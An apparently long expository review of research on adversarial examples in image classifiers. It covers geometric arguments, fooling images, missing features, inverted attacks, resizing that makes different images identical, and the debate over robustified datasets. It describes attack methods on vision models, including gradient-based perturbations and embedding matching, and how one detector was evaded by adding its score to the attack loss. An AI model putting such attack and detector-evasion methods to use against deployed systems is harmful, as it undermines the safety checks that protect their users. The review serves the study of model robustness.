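One of the early arguments uses an artificial task. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one of radius 1.3 around it. They proved that if a classifier gets a small share of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is at most about

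Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions. With 500 dimensions and 99% accuracy, this is 0.10, although two random points on the sphere are typically 1.4 apart. One of their networks made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet an attack found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18. The theorem doesn't apply to a perfect classifier, and a simpler network with unlimited training data did become perfect.

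Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to perfect classifiers. Suppose a classifier assigns a class no more than half the cube. With a misprint in the exponent corrected, their theorem gives the chance that a random member of the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε. It is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube. If the class is spread evenly, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the chance is at least 99.3%. (In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) derived limits on robustness for images from a smooth generative model, again for any classifier.)

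Real photographs are spread very unevenly through image space, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. This makes U enormous and can reduce the guarantee to nothing. To illustrate this, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits so that each pixel became a block of identical pixels. Networks with standard training were easier to fool on the larger images, but the researchers proved that the best achievable robustness didn't get worse once they scaled the attack budget with image size. They also found that CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool than networks trained on digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although both kinds of image have almost the same number of values.

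Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, made this objection precise. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if most of the probability of at least one class sits in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension. This is because the points safe from attack form the core of the classifier's region for that class, and in high dimensions the core takes up almost none of that region's volume. Shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% leaves only about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its volume.

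People recognize photographs despite small changes, so Pal and colleagues infer that photographs are probably concentrated in this way. They also proved a converse, that a robust classifier exists if each class sits mostly in its own small region and these regions stay apart when expanded by twice the attack budget. The classifier gives each region's label to everything within the attack budget of that region. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) supports this conclusion. In its experiments with handwritten digits, the optimal classifier became harder to fool as the number of pixels grew relative to the dimension of the data.

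This construction counts against the claim by Salvatore and colleagues that networks must have low-dimensional regions to be robust. It fixes the labels only near real photographs, so a classifier could confidently assign every image of static to some class, giving its regions all 3,072 dimensions, and still withstand every attack on a photograph. Existing networks may not behave like this, since distances from static and from photographs are correlated, but the geometry allows it.

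Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked how concentrated real images are by measuring the volume of a box around at least 30,000 altered copies of the images in each class. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average result corresponds to about 10^−1067 of the cube. The density U is then so high that the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues makes no prediction.

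Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolutions. To fool one adversarially trained network on 90% of the seed photographs, an attack needed a mean squared change per value 30 times smaller at 400 by 400 pixels than at 64 by 64. The total Euclidean length of the change rose only from 2.9 to 3.2, but in the larger images it was spread over 39 times as many values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the network design is the cause. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

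### What training leaves unchanged

Even if a robust classifier exists, standard training may not find it. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies small networks whose training data all lie in a flat subspace of the input space. Standard training changes the first layer's weights only along that subspace, because the gradient for each weight vector is a combination of training inputs. In directions perpendicular to the subspace, the weights keep their random starting values. Under certain conditions, moving along a single perpendicular direction can then change the network's answer for any input in the subspace.

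Random weights are enough to make convolutional networks vulnerable too. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this for untrained networks that choose between two classes. Their argument has three parts:

- The network's output is usually small, at most some constant a.
- The gradient with respect to the input usually has a length of at least some constant C.
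- The gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from the input.

Moving the input a distance of 2a/C against the output's sign therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. They also proved that a single gradient step is enough with at least 95% probability. For a typical input, the step's length is comparable to the size of a single input value, up to a constant that depends on the network's design.

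*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) had already shown that such examples exist, but at a greater distance from the original input and without a way to find them. The newer theorem requires a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU. "Most" in its title refers to networks with random weights, so the result doesn't cover trained ones.

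If the geometric view is right, adversarial examples should persist whichever features a filter removes. A robustified dataset has as many images as the original, and they still occupy a tiny part of the cube. The loss in standard training depends only on the network's outputs for those images, so nothing directly stops the "cat" region from spreading through the rest of the cube and passing close to photographs of dogs. Adversarial training penalizes this, at least within the attack budget around each training image.

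The view also implies that networks with standard training on robustified images should have perceptual manifolds with nearly as many dimensions as those of ordinary networks. Researchers could test this, but none of the 18 networks in the study was trained on such images.

Closeness alone can't explain the experiments with relabelled images, however. Networks trained on deer images with faint "dog" perturbations and the label "dog" learned to recognize real dogs, so at least some of the directions that lead into the "dog" region must match patterns in photographs of dogs. If the region were merely large and nearby, an attack could reach it through changes that have nothing to do with real dogs.

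## The view that robustness tests overlook different images given the same prediction

An older line of research also studies the static that standard networks confidently label "cat", and treats such images as a separate kind of error. Robustness tests count only sensitivity-based adversarial examples, in which a small change to the image changes the prediction. They can't detect the opposite error, in which the image changes enough that its label no longer fits but the prediction stays the same. Researchers who study this error attribute it to features that a network ignores, and if they are right, removing non-robust features won't fix it.

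### Fooling images

A year after Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed that networks also assign confident labels to pictures in which people see no object. They made these pictures, which they called fooling images, with an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step, the algorithm randomly changes one of these images, and the result replaces the current best image of any class for which it scores higher.

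Fewer than 50 generations of evolution produced static that a network trained on handwritten digits labelled as particular digits with 99.99% confidence. High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet. The median across its 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations of changing single pixels, although 45 classes passed 99%. Nguyen and colleagues then evolved small formulas that set a pixel's colour from its position, which tend to produce symmetrical, repeating patterns. The median confidence for these images reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

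The patterns shared features with the classes the network predicted. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one element, and erasing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn parts and textures more than the overall structure of an object. An image can score highly with only a feature that distinguishes the class from the others in the training set.

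### Needless and missing features

*Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) explains the two errors by comparing the features a network uses with those people use. In its toy example, each input is three numbers. People classify the inputs by the first and second, but in the training data the first and third also separate the classes perfectly, and the network learns to use those.

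The third number is a needless feature, so an attacker can change it to alter the network's answer without people noticing. The second number is a missing feature, so the network's answer stays the same even when an attacker changes that number enough for people to see the other class.

This difference is a reason not to rely on removal, since deleting a needless feature from the training images doesn't teach a network to use a missing one. In the earlier example of dogs and cats, removing the faint texture leaves a network that uses only the ears. If someone then edits a picture of a dog to have a cat's eyes, muzzle and body but keeps the dog's ears, the network still labels it "dog".

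Removal could still help indirectly. If the remaining features were not enough to fit the training labels, the network would have to learn others, which might include the ones people use. Robustified datasets largely prevent this. If the robust network used to filter the images does not respond to muzzles, then muzzles in the rebuilt images should carry no information about the class, and learning them would not help a new network fit the labels.

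This argument predicts a further weakness in networks trained on robustified images, but it doesn't explain the weakness researchers have measured. The 2.0% accuracy at 8/255 comes from small changes to images that alter the prediction, and missing features don't directly cause those errors.

A network can be highly accurate even when it misses some features. Tang and colleagues returned to the task of telling two spheres apart, this time in 100 dimensions with radii of 0.8 and 1. Their network could respond to at most 90 of the 100 directions, yet it misclassified fewer than one random point in 10,000. Ninety directions are normally enough because the squared coordinates along them add up to at most 0.64 for a point on the inner sphere, but average 0.9 on the outer sphere, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. However, an attacker can move any point on the inner sphere along the ten ignored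 directions until it reaches the outer one, without changing the network's output.

Tang and colleagues also point out that a classifier that gives every input the same answer is immune to ordinary attacks. The example overstates the problem with robust accuracy, because such a classifier would score only 10% on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy does measure whether a network can tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, but not where its answer changes as one turns into the other.

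To attack real networks, Tang and colleagues trained a generative model that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from the list. They adjusted the list until a second classifier assigned the rebuilt image to the intended new class, while keeping the attacked network's prediction unchanged. One handwritten 4 became a 5 that the network still labelled 4 with 99.41% confidence. They also altered 1,000 photographs of faces so that a man appeared to be a woman or the reverse, and tested whether FaceNet, a face-recognition network, still matched each altered photograph to the original. The attack succeeded 69.8% of the time, as judged by thirty annotators. Retraining FaceNet on ordinary small-perturbation attacks hardly helped, since it still got at most 14% of the altered faces right.

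### Matching internal representations

Later work looked for different images that have the same internal representation in a network, before any classifier assigns a label. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. The main model in their tests turns an image of 150,528 values into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that other software can use for classification or search.

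Their method takes a starting image x₀ and a target image x_t, and uses the gradient to find a change Δ that minimizes

½ ‖ f(x₀ + Δ) − f(x_t) ‖²

where f gives the embedding. The search took between about 3,000 and 25,000 steps, depending on the step size, and the finished image looked the same as the starting one. In this way they gave photographs of a church, some golf carts and a strawberry nearly the same embedding as a photograph of a boy with a tench, which is a fish. The model then classified all of them alike. Conversely, pictures of cats that people couldn't tell apart had very different embeddings, and the model classified the altered ones as a dog, a racing car, a panda and so on.

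Salman and colleagues explain both results with a linear approximation. For small changes,

f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + J · Δ

where J is a table of slopes with 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns. At least 149,504 independent directions therefore leave the embedding unchanged, to this approximation. In other directions it changes very fast. Along the directions that their search followed, the embedding changed about 100 times faster than along random ones.

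The matched pairs are weaker evidence of missing features than they appear. The image of the church has the same embedding as the image of the boy with the fish only because the researchers altered its pixels invisibly. It is therefore an ordinary sensitivity-based adversarial example, and it doesn't show that the model ignores the difference between churches and fish. Directions that leave the embedding unchanged are not a defect in themselves, because any system that compresses 150,528 numbers into 1,024 has them, even one that makes no visual errors. They matter only if they contain differences that people care about. The same caution applies to the results in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025), which reports that similar matching reduced a medical-image classifier's accuracy to between 5% and 6%.

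*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting from a blank canvas. Its method, SPOOK, uses only the similarity score. It alters randomly chosen pixels and keeps the changes that bring the canvas closer to the embedding of a target text or image. On average, SPOOK changed fewer than 1% of the pixel values, yet the nearly blank images were rated more similar to their targets than the real images paired with those targets. With a biomedical model, canvases that showed no recognizable anatomy matched clinical reports better than the real radiology images the reports described. These are fooling images for current models, and a search engine that ranks pictures by similarity would place them above genuine ones.

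### An attack with a minimum size

Borji (2022), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, turned the usual attack around. With D for the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′, and f for the prediction, the inverted attack requires

D(x, x′) > ε_l and f(x′) = y

so the change must exceed a lower bound ε_l while the network keeps the correct label y. Imagine a graph of accuracy against the size of the change. For people, accuracy starts high and falls as the image deteriorates. Ordinary attacks pull down the left end of a network's curve, where the changes are small, and the inverted attack lifts the right end.

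Borji wanted an image that the network still recognizes but people no longer do. Nobody can ask people about every image during a search, so the search uses distance from the original image instead. Distance is a rough substitute for human judgement, because brightening a whole photograph can move it far from the original without hiding anything.

A follow-up by Borji (2026), also titled *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, finally put the images in front of people. The attack in that paper works like projected gradient descent (PGD) with two changes. Each of its 60 steps moves the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss for the correct class, and if the image is then closer to the original than ε_l, the search pushes it out to that distance. In symbols, with g for the gradient, α for the step size, Π for the pushing-out and "clip" for keeping pixel values between 0 and 1:

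x_next = Π( clip( x − α · g ) )

Borji attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with minimum Euclidean distances of up to 16. A distance of 16 is about nine times the maximum that a budget of 8/255 allows, and typically means changing each pixel value by 29% of its full range.

Five people then viewed the attacked images, unaltered photographs, and photographs with random noise of the same Euclidean length as the attack. For each image, they chose one of the ten classes or "cannot tell". Borji also tested a VGG-11 network that was not used in the attack, as a stand-in for a human viewer. The table gives the share of correct answers.

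| Minimum distance | Attacked network | People | People, noise | VGG-11 | VGG-11, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 88% | 81% | 96.5% | 54% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 8 | 100% | 37% | 44% | 64% | 15% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 5% | 48.5% | 14.5% |

The 100% partly reflects selection, because Borji kept only images on which the attack had worked. But the attack worked almost every time, so the selection makes little difference. The human figures are much less certain. The 8% at a distance of 16 comes from one correct judgement out of twelve, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 25%. Still, the fall from 85% is too large to be chance.

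People did about as badly with random noise, and the sample is too small to distinguish the two conditions. The pilot therefore shows that people can't recognize small photographs after a change this large, which is unsurprising. It is remarkable, though, that the attacked network still assigns the same label.

VGG-11 did much better on the attacked images than on the noisy ones. Borji takes this to mean that the attack preserves more of the visible object than noise does. But VGG-11 also classified nearly half of the images correctly at a distance where people got only 8% right, so it is a poor stand-in for people. Every step of the attack lowers the loss for the correct class, so VGG-11 more likely did better because the attack adds patterns that both networks associate with that class, much as the perturbations in relabelled adversarial datasets do.

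If so, the attack doesn't show that networks are insensitive to large changes. Random noise of the same size reduced VGG-11's accuracy almost to chance. The attacked network probably keeps predicting the same label because the search keeps adding evidence for it while the rest of the image degrades. In Tang and colleagues' terms, the attack exploits needless features at least as much as missing ones.

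Borji repeated the comparison with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and got opposite results on small and large photographs. On CIFAR-10, at a distance of 8, CLIP recognized 66% of the attacked images and 17% of the noisy ones. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, at a distance of 100, it recognized 33% of the attacked images and 61% of the noisy ones. Because these photographs have many more pixels, a distance of 100 is about as severe as 16 on CIFAR-10. So the attack seems to destroy more of the content than noise does on larger photographs. But CLIP is also a network, so it may respond to some of the added patterns.

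### Failed warnings and weak transfer

A system could refuse to answer when an image looks wrong. Borji tested two common warnings based on a network's outputs. One flags images whose highest class probability is low, and the other combines all the class scores into a single "energy" value. With thresholds that would flag 5% of ordinary photographs, neither flagged any attacked images. This follows almost directly from the attack, which lowers the loss for a class and so raises the network's confidence in it.

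The network also appeared perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy. But that calculation counts the original label as correct even when nobody can see the object, and whether the label is still correct in those cases is the point in dispute.

A third warning uses the Mahalanobis distance between an image's internal features and those of the training photographs. It flagged every attacked image, even at a minimum distance of 1. People still recognized 88% of the images at that distance, so it seems to detect traces of the attack rather than the loss of a recognizable object. It is also easy to evade. When Borji added the Mahalanobis distance to the loss as a small penalty, detection fell from 100% to 0% and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

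Images made with the inverted attack rarely transfer to other networks at ImageNet scale. Nie and colleagues attacked four ImageNet networks, using 1,000 photographs that all four classified correctly. With a perturbation size of 80 on the 0–255 scale, the attacked network kept the original label for 43.5% to 94.4% of the images, depending on the network and the version of the attack. The other networks gave that label to fewer than 4%. Borji found that transfer declined as the images became more complex, from about 97% for handwritten digits to 36% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for the ImageNet photographs.

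Weak transfer is evidence against the idea that this attack reveals missing features. If the attack changed only features that networks generally ignore, the other networks would keep the label too. They don't, so they must be responding to what the attack changed. At ImageNet scale, the attack seems to rely mainly on quirks of one network, like the adversarial bugs that Nakkiran described.

The older fooling images transferred better. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns for one ImageNet network, a second network with the same design but different starting weights gave about 64% of them the same label. The figure was 17% to 21% between two different designs. These patterns often include colours and textures typical of the class, which probably explains why other networks respond to them.

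### When keeping the label is a mistake

The most obvious defence of the networks is that nobody trained them to reject meaningless images. A classifier with ten classes must divide all its probability among them, so a confident "dog" for an image of static means only that "dog" fits better than the other nine. Nguyen and colleagues similarly explained that standard training teaches a network p(y | x), the probability of a label given an image, but not p(x), the probability of the image itself. A model that also learned p(x) could discount its answer for an image unlike anything in its training data.

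Training a network to reject fooling images has had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues retrained networks with an extra class for these images. On handwritten digits, an evolutionary algorithm still found new fooling images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence, even after 15 rounds. On ImageNet, the median confidence dropped from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained ImageNet network also put into the extra class 45 of 70 recognizable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of formula. It had apparently learned to detect how a picture was drawn rather than whether it showed an object.

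Another objection is that the unchanged prediction may be correct. Borji (2022) describes a self-driving car approaching a green traffic light while an attacker degrades the camera image. However bad the image, the car is right to answer "green" unless the light has turned red. A network might also read a poor image better than people can. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that mistakes in object recognition are hard to define, and that if a mistake meant disagreeing with people, people could never make one.

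Both objections have some force, but how much depends on what the altered image shows:

- **Another class.** When a handwritten 4 becomes a 5 and the network still answers "4", the answer is wrong. The network learned both digits in training, so it can't be excused for never having seen the new class. These are the clearest failures, but most of the examples are handwritten digits.
- **Nothing recognizable.** No label is right for static, so the error is the network's confidence, and the objection about training applies. Fooling images belong here, and so do most of Borji's images at the largest distances. At distances of 12 and 16, people chose "cannot tell" about 80% of the time and named a wrong class in only about four of 35 judgements.
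- **A degraded version of the same object.** Here the network should keep its label. At a distance of 5, people still recognized 63% of Borji's images, and an ordinary robustness test would penalize a network for changing its answer.

The inverted attack's success rate counts both degraded and unrecognizable images, and the share of each depends on the minimum distance. The attack also gives little evidence about images that show another class, because its loss doesn't steer the image towards one.

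### Differences lost before the network

Sometimes the missing feature never reaches the network. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, usually receive a resized copy of the image. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) found that resizing alone can turn two pictures with different correct answers into bit-for-bit identical inputs to a model.

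Resizing software computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of nearby old ones. When the common bicubic method halves an image, changes of 1, −3, 3 and −1 steps to four neighbouring pixels in a row cancel exactly in every sum. Any multiple of this pattern also cancels, so the researchers could make it strong enough to see and repeat it over several rows to draw a mark. In one pair, the first picture has three marks and the second has two, but the model receives the same data for both. So it can't count the marks correctly in both, whatever features it learned in training.

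The construction worked for 17 of the 20 resizing configurations that Cakiroglu and colleagues checked, all of which shrink the image by a whole-number factor. But it has little to do with everyday errors. The researchers first had to bring 200 benchmark images to a suitable size, and only 48 of them could hide a mark. The mark was clearly legible in just eight.

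## Did the removal fail, or is removal not enough?

Standard training on robustified CIFAR-10 images gave only 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, and researchers disagree about why. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Ang Li and colleagues, 2023) suggests that robust features alone may not be enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues reply that the network was also relying on non-robust features, which had come back. If Li's explanation is right, even a perfect filter would leave networks vulnerable, whereas if Crawford's is right, the filter failed and the result does not refute the theory of non-robust features.

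### Fragile features outside supervised learning

Ang Li and colleagues first asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks trained without labels. Ordinary classifiers learn from labelled images, which is supervised learning. Self-supervised methods train the network on a task that needs no labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to match two altered copies of the same photograph. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise added to an image.

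The researchers made a robust and a non-robust version of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, largely following the 2019 recipes. In the non-robust version, each image changed by a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, so the pattern that matched the label was too faint to see. They trained a network on each version with each method, then used the labels to fit a simple linear classifier to the network's output. To compare the methods fairly, they calculated

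relative usefulness = (accuracy after training on one version) / (accuracy after training on the original images)

| Training method | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, non-robust | Tiny-ImageNet, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Masked images | 0.896 | 0.307 | 0.691 | 0.134 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.141 |

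Robust features kept most of their usefulness with every method. Non-robust features were slightly more useful than robust ones to supervised networks on CIFAR-10, but much less useful to networks trained with the other methods.

These non-robust features came from a supervised network, which could have favoured supervised learning, so Ang Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from self-supervised networks. On CIFAR-10, a new contrastive network trained on features from another contrastive network reached 60.02% accuracy, but a supervised network trained on the same features reached only 18.71%, where guessing gives 10%. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method rather than truly useful features of the data.

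That goes further than the results support. Ilyas and colleagues called a feature useful if it predicts the label, which doesn't depend on the network used. Recording a faint "dog" pattern does little to help a network fill in the hidden half of a deer, so the network may discard the pattern before the linear classifier is trained on the labels. The experiment therefore shows more about which patterns each method picks up than about which patterns are in the photographs.

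The gap between methods also depends partly on the details of the attack. In one test, an attack on the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while an attack on a supervised network's classification loss reduced that network's accuracy to 0.78%. But when the researchers simplified the contrastive attack to just push the image's internal representation away from the original, accuracy fell to 33.20%. They acknowledge that the distinction between methods is not absolute.

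### Two sets of robustness figures

Ang Li and colleagues then measured the robustness of networks trained on robustified CIFAR-10 images. They used AutoAttack at 4/255, half the usual budget.

| Training method | Original images | Robustified images |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.00% | 3.52% |
| Contrastive | 0.22% | 0.23% |
| Masked images | 2.33% | 2.73% |
| Diffusion | 3.41% | 2.54% |

Robustified images made almost no difference to the self-supervised networks. Using a robust contrastive network as the filter didn't help either, with a best result of 2.21%. The researchers concluded that the weakness may not come from the data alone, and that robustness probably also requires changing how the network is trained, such as by using adversarial training.

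The supervised result is less certain than it looks, because two versions of the paper give very different figures. In the conference version, a supervised network trained on images filtered through a Euclidean-robust network scored 3.65% under AutoAttack at a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Another version gives 18.93% for the same test, and has an appendix on data augmentation, the random changes that researchers make to images during training:

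| Augmentation | Unaltered images | Euclidean 0.5 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

The 20.76% is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with projected gradient descent (PGD) in 2019. That part of their result seems to hold against a much stronger attack, at least with augmentation. Ang Li and colleagues point out that Tsilivis and colleagues trained without augmentation, which may help explain why they found so little protection.

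The version with the higher figures also draws a softer conclusion, that robust features alone can't achieve "universal" robustness, meaning robustness across training methods. Even so, 12.76% at half the usual budget is poor protection, and the self-supervised results are the same in both versions.

The larger difficulty is the one that Garaev and colleagues ran into, that the filtered images may not contain only robust features.

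### How the fragile features come back

Crawford and colleagues checked what attacks were exploiting in a network trained on robustified CIFAR-10 images. Their ensemble score is low when an attack hardly affects other networks trained the same way. Of the successful attacks, 40.3% scored below 0.10 at a perturbation size of 3/255, 30.9% at 5/255 and 9.6% at 8/255. By this measure, most attacks at 8/255 changed features that all the networks shared, and few exploited a bug in one network.

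Multiplying these shares by the error rates gives an approximate number of failures of each kind per 100 test images:

| Budget | Training | Score below 0.10 | Score of 0.10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | Standard, original images | 14 | 85 |
| 5/255 | Standard, robustified images | 28 | 63 |
| 5/255 | Adversarial, original images | 9 | 12 |
| 8/255 | Standard, original images | 0 | 99 |
| 8/255 | Standard, robustified images | 9 | 89 |
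| 8/255 | Adversarial, original images | 14 | 24 |

At a budget of 8/255, the network trained on robustified images failed on about 60 more images per 100 than the adversarially trained one, and apparent bugs account for none of the difference. At 5/255, they account for 19 of the 70 extra failures. Bugs therefore seem to explain some of the gap at smaller budgets, although Crawford and colleagues emphasize the result at 8/255.

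Their other evidence is the second-order dataset they built with this network as the filter. Its images mostly still looked like the pictures the search had started from, which they take as a sign that the network had learned non-robust features.

This adds less evidence than it seems to. The search stops changing a picture once the network's internal list of numbers matches the target. If the picture still looks the same, a small change was enough to produce the match, which is about what we would expect from a network with 2.0% robust accuracy. A network full of bugs might well give the same result. A better test would be to train a new network on the second-order images and see how well it classifies real photographs. It could do well only if the invisible changes contained patterns that real photographs share.

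The ensemble scores are also limited because PGD tends to exploit features when the budget is large, even if bugs are available too. The 9.6% measures what the attack used, not how vulnerable the network would be if the fragile features were really gone. Crawford and colleagues make a good case that the 2.0% can't be blamed on robust features, but they haven't shown that robust features would be enough.

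They argue that fragile features return because the features a network uses depend on how it processes the images as well as on the dataset. A robust network may recognize a dog by the whole outline of its ear, while a new network may get the same label from a few pixels along the edge. The training images are identical, and standard training doesn't penalize the second solution. In their view, the gap in robustness comes from trying to put robust features into a dataset at all.

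The two sides therefore agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Ang Li and colleagues also found that networks learn different patterns from the same images depending on how they are trained, and both groups expect that filtering the data won't replace adversarial training. They still disagree about whether a network that used only robust features would be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

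### Robust features can still make a weak classifier

The answer depends partly on the definition of a robust feature, which only requires the feature to point to the right class on average during an attack. Suppose a feature reads 2 in favour of the right class on one image in five and 0.5 on the rest. A classifier that uses only this feature is right every time. An attacker who can lower the reading by 0.6 leaves it at 1.4 on the clear images and −0.1 on the others. The average is then

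0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.2

This is above zero, so the feature counts as robust. But the classifier now gets only one image in five right.

Robust features can't do worse than this kind of average when a classifier simply adds them up with positive weights. The attacker has to choose one change for the whole image, and no single change can hurt the total more than the worst change for each feature separately:

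min over δ of Σ w_f · y · f(x + δ) ≥ Σ w_f · (min over δ of y · f(x + δ))

If every feature is robust, the average on the right-hand side is positive, so the total also points to the correct class on average. Robust accuracy can still be low, so under the literal definition, robust features alone don't guarantee protection. A stricter definition could require a feature to survive attack on nearly every image, but the filter would then have to find such features in photographs.

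### Small pieces of meaningful patterns

Even a better filter might not separate fragile features from robust ones. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue that many fragile features respond to small parts of patterns that mean something to people, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They call these features entangled with the robust ones. Other fragile features may respond to accidents of the dataset unrelated to the visible object.

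A part of a feature can be fragile even when the whole is robust. Suppose a dog's ear changes 400 pixel values by 0.05 each, in a fixed pattern, and a cat's ear changes them by the same amounts in the opposite direction. The Euclidean length of the dog's pattern is 0.05 × √400 = 1, so an attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 can weaken it by half but can't reverse it. The part of the pattern in just 25 of those pixel values has a length of 0.05 × √25 = 0.25. The same attacker can turn that part fully into the cat's version, because doing so takes a change of twice its length, or 0.5.

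Any image that contains the whole ear also contains the 25 values. A filter can't delete the fragile feature and keep the robust one, because the difference lies in how much of the ear a network reads. (With a limit on each pixel value, the small part would be as hard to reverse as the whole, so the fragile part would have to be fainter instead of smaller.)

Springer and colleagues tested for entanglement using two of the 2019 datasets. They trained networks on the relabelled images, which should teach only fragile features, and tested them on the robustified photographs, in which only a robust network's features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks could do no better than chance.

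The experiments first used random labels, then fixed labels to rule out leaked robust features. If fragile features don't help, the fixed labels should push accuracy below chance. The experiments also varied the Euclidean budget used to train the robust filter. ImageNet-9 is a set of larger photographs in nine animal groups.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, random labels | CIFAR-10, fixed labels | ImageNet-9, random labels | ImageNet-9, fixed labels |
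|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8% | 21.9% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| Filter budget 1/16 | 23.3% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
| Filter budget 1/4 | 22.1% | 12.8% | 24.6% | 21.8% |
| Filter budget 1/2 | 23.4% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| Filter budget 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% | 31.4% | 23.7% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on ImageNet-9. The fixed-label results on CIFAR-10 are barely above chance, but accuracy should be even lower if the robust features were misleading the network and nothing else were helping it. On ImageNet-9, accuracy is about twice chance, which is much better evidence that something else is helping.

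Alternatively, the search that builds a robustified image may add fragile patterns as a side effect of producing the robust ones, even if the two aren't linked in real photographs. The experiment can't distinguish this from entanglement. Either way, the robustified images contain fragile patterns that a network can use, which supports Crawford and colleagues.

In the table, accuracy dropped between a filter with no robustness and one with a budget of 1/16. Raising the budget from 1/16 to 1 made little difference on CIFAR-10, and with random labels on ImageNet-9 accuracy rose. These results give little support to Springer and colleagues, who expected fewer useful features to survive as the filter became more robust and describe accuracy as falling with the filter's budget. A more robust filter alone therefore looks unlikely to remove the fragile patterns.

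They also suggest why a network might learn only the parts. Networks tend to learn simple functions first and, as in Li and Li's model, learn little more once the loss is small. If a network can tell dogs from cats in the training images using 25 pixel values, further training does little to teach it the other 375.

### Three features in two dimensions

Robust and fragile features may also be hard to separate because of superposition, where a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions. How fragile a feature is then depends on which other features share its dimensions, and filtering the training images doesn't control that.

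Take a network that has to record the evidence for three classes, a₁, a₂ and a₃, using only two numbers. It gives each class a direction in the plane:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (−0.6, 0.8)

The network stores h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. It scores each class by multiplying h by that class's direction, which gives

z₁ = a₁ − 0.6a₃

z₂ = a₂ + 0.8a₃

z₃ = a₃ − 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂

Suppose the evidence for the three classes is 1, 0.5 and 0. The scores are 1, 0.5 and −0.2, and the network correctly picks the first class. An attacker who can change each piece of evidence by 0.2 changes the three values to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The first class still has the most evidence, so it is still the correct answer. But the scores become 0.68, 0.86 and 0.28, and the network picks the second class.

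The attack works because raising a₃ lowers the first class's score and raises the second's, although the third class is irrelevant to the choice between them. With three dimensions, the network could keep the directions at right angles, in which case the scores would equal the evidence and the same attack would fail. The interference does little harm on ordinary inputs if only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together.

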